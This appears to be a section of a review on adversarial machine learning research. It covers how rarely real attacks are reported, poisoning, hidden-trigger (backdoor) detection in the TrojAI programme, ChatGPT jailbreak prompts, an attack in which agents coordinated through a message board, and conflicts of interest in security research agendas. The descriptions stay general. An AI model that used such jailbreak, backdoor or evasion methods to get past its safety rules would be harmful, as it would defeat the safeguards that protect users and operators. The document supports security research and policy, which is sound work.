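In September 2022 there were very few public records of attacks on AI. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, had collected 15 case studies, but Musser and colleagues thought only one, Tay, looked like a real attack of a type that researchers study. They also found one clear case of malicious poisoning in the AI Incident Database and one machine-learning model flaw in the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*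 (2023) similarly concluded that many cases others had called "real-world" were demonstrations by academics, and that it was unclear who would want to carry out such attacks in earnest.

Attacks on AI models may be rare, or companies may not report them. Workshop participants told Musser and colleagues that flaws in AI attract a lot of attention, which gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Repairing a model may mean retraining it at great expense, so publicity can also alert attackers to a weakness that will remain unfixed. Some companies may prefer not to look for attacks, and others have security staff who wouldn't recognise one. A researcher who wants to study an attack that companies have concealed will struggle to convince reviewers that it exists.

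Governments hold back other information. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues consistently said that foreign states were targeting American AI, and they rated having the government share intelligence about such threats with AI companies as the second most important project. University researchers mostly can't see this intelligence, so they have to guess how a state would attack or study an attacker they can imitate. Some experts may also know of secret work that has solved a problem or shown it to be hopeless. Gekker and colleagues tried to find out about unpublished projects by asking informally.

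Access to models is a further obstacle. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, describes a "visibility gap" between researchers, who often assume that they can inspect a system's data and models, and the people who run power or water systems, who often depend on components that only the vendor can inspect. Models with public weights are easier to study, but researchers may learn a lot about one without knowing whether the vendor's product has the same weaknesses.

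### Whether the gap has narrowed

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap remains, but some of that work repeats the older findings. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), for instance, says that most research on attacks concerns altered inputs, while practitioners worry most about poisoning and theft. It cites earlier studies for this claim, so it doesn't show what practitioners thought in 2025.

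*A No-Defense Defense*, from May 2026, makes a better argument about network intrusion detectors. An attacker normally can't see the detector's gradients or send it test queries. The features of network traffic also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change one freely, as they could a pixel in an image. These obstacles come from how people build and use the detectors, and probably haven't changed much since 2022.

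In critical infrastructure, *SoK* also finds that researchers measure what AI can do in controlled settings, while defenders have to wait for people to check and approve each response. It adds that researchers tend to test one self-contained system, although a real failure might spread from one sector to another.

Two other studies set out to measure the gap again. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) followed the model of the interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues and asked, among other things, whether time and money affect the adoption of security practices. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) more directly compares 47 AI vendors' policies on reporting flaws with 320 incidents involving those vendors and 359 papers from leading security conferences. This is better than asking people what worries them because it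 includes actual incidents. But the incidents come from journalists, users and researchers, so attacks that companies have concealed are missing here too.

The gap is probably narrowest for language models, though nobody seems to have measured it by repeating the survey by Grosse and colleagues at companies that use them. Musser and colleagues note that within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, users were working together on prompts that made it ignore its safety rules. Academics who study jailbreaks can attack the same product in the same way. The investigations after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face also gave researchers an unusually detailed account of a real intrusion.

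### Preparing for later attacks

Researchers have good reasons to study attacks that nobody uses. Criminals use simple tactics because they still work. Once defenders block those, attackers will look for something better, and work on a defence that takes five years to develop has to start before they find it. Difficult attacks also get easier when someone publishes a program that carries them out.

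An unrealistic assumption can also become realistic. In 2023 few companies let outsiders see their models' weights, but now anyone can download many language models. If a company adapts one, the public original gives an attacker a good starting point. Before most people had seen agents coordinate through a shared message board, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues wrote about it, and the July attack involved such a board.

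Researchers can also use gradients without believing that attackers do, just as an engineer can crash a car into a wall at a fixed speed without predicting that people will drive that way. A gradient helps a tester quickly find a weakness that a patient attacker might find by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) addresses the objection that attackers may not use gradients by noting that an attacker without them could change a file at random, keep whichever change works best, and repeat.

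Work on hidden triggers supports the researchers' reply. The teams in IARPA's TrojAI programme learned to search for triggers in image classifiers, then adapted the search to language models. Evaluators tested the adapted search mostly on simple triggers, but defenders had a method to start from when language models came into wide use.

Adversarial training did not carry over nearly as well, because automated searches for damaging text are too slow and weak to supply the attacks it needs.

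The difference seems to be how closely each method depended on images. A hidden trigger can be a patch in an image or a phrase in text, but adversarial training needed inputs that a computer could adjust smoothly. The lesson that testers must design attacks for the specific defence they are testing depends on images even less, and applied to language models immediately.

Two cases are too few to tell how often early work proves useful, and nobody appears to have counted. The researchers' reply could also justify almost any project, since nobody can rule out that an attack will matter one day. A funder could ask applicants to name the later attack they have in mind and say which part of their method would still work on a different kind of model. This would add a question about the method to Gilmer and colleagues' request for a plausible attacker.

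### The 2022 workshop's recommendations

The workshop reported by Musser and colleagues brought together people from industry, universities, government and the law. A majority endorsed three recommendations about research:

- Researchers who attack AI models should work more closely with cybersecurity practitioners, to find out which threats are realistic.
- Public funding for AI should give more weight to security, including free tools that help engineers add defences. One participant observed that a developer can add a model to a product in two lines of code, while the defences can take hundreds.
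- Governments should provide places to test AI models, or make audits possible, as well as writing standards. The US government already ran a voluntary test for face-recognition software that could serve as an example.

They also wanted organisations to share information about attacks, because no trusted forum existed for doing so in confidence. Four years later, experts still put information sharing near the top of the Irregular and RAND list, so any sharing that has started since is evidently not enough.

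These proposals are sensible but hardly address the incentives that Musser and colleagues blamed. An academic who spends a year learning how a hospital protects its systems may still publish less than a colleague who improves an attack on a standard set of images. Universities and conferences would have to reward the first kind of work. Conferences could, for example, reserve places for studies of systems in use and for careful retests of published defences.

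### Agendas written by people who sell security

Three of the Irregular and RAND agenda's authors work for Irregular, which tests and audits AI systems, and two of them founded the company and own shares in it. According to the agenda's disclosure statement, Irregular could profit from four of the recommendations: specifications for red teams, protocols for audits, public-private partnerships and security standards. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that makes tools for overseeing agents. Watertight could gain from the recommendations on managing the risks of agents, limiting their permissions and formally verifying security. Between them, the two companies could benefit from seven of the agenda's eighteen areas.

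The statement is unusually frank. It also says that Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop and reviewed the text of the priority areas. It covers only these two companies, though another author works for Palo Alto Networks, which also sells security products and services.

RAND, which employs several of the authors, arranged an independent peer review. The reviewers had to declare their own interests and could not have a financial stake in organisations the recommendations might affect. They read the full disclosure before starting the review. RAND asked them whether the method could systematically favour the people with conflicts of interest, and whether the evidence justified the recommendations.

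Disclosing interests is a good safeguard because a reviewer who knows that a company sells audits will look harder at a recommendation for more audits. Having different people rate importance and effort also gives some protection.

Reviewers see the paper after its authors have made most of the choices. Researchers from Irregular and RAND drew up the first list of projects, chose whom to invite and merged the proposals. They did not record the initial interviews. Reviewers can question a recommendation in the paper, but they can't easily notice a good project that nobody proposed. People who sell audits may also sincerely overestimate the value of audits, because their work is finding the problems that audits reveal.

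The general case for audits doesn't depend on Irregular, since the UK government also wants a better market in them. The conflict of interest matters more in the details, because a specification for red teams that demands a certain number of person-years or a particular kind of experience may determine which companies can compete for the work. It would be wise to have people with nothing to sell write that specification. Gekker and colleagues could also publish the effort ratings and the list of existing projects behind their scores, so that competitors and critics could check the scores.

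### Who is on the panels

Seven of the fourteen participants in the workshop for the Irregular and RAND agenda came from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The published table has no category for universities, though academics contributed to the project in other ways. The organisers found participants largely through their professional networks and did not pay them. This favours people whom the organisers already know and whose employers will give them time to take part.

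The IAPS survey had nearly the opposite mix of respondents. About half of those who described their jobs were academics, and one person worked mainly for a government. Both exercises could easily have missed people who run AI systems in small companies, hospitals or local government. Even if they know little about neural networks, these people know which safeguards their staff will switch off. Musser and colleagues also recommended that security researchers consult both the communities that AI systems affect and people who study bias in AI.

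Geography further narrows the range of problems studied. Most of the organisations in the 2020 interviews were in the United States or Europe, and 77% of the respondents in the survey by Grosse and colleagues worked for companies based in Europe or North America. The people consulted might not think of an attack that is common elsewhere, perhaps one on mobile payments.

Experts who rate their own fields have a different conflict of interest. In the IAPS survey, an academic who agrees that $10 million would bring significant advances in her area is also saying that people like her could make good use of the money. A disclosure statement wouldn't normally list this interest, though it may be as strong as a shareholder's.

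O'Brien and colleagues hoped that having everyone rate their own fields would make any bias more uniform. If all experts exaggerate by about the same amount, the ranking changes very little. But experts in some fields may be more enthusiastic than those in others. Suppose two areas both deserve 4.0 for importance and 3.5 for tractability, which multiply to a score of 14. If the experts in one of them add 0.3 to each rating, its score rises to 16.3. In the published ranking, that would move it from between 31st and 41st place to between 15th and 23rd.

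The organisers could ask each expert to rate two areas outside her own field as well, and publish the insiders' and outsiders' averages side by side without identifying anyone. This would be better than excluding specialists, who know most about what is feasible. A large difference wouldn't show which group was right, since outsiders may know less, but a funder would know to ask the insiders for their reasons before paying them.
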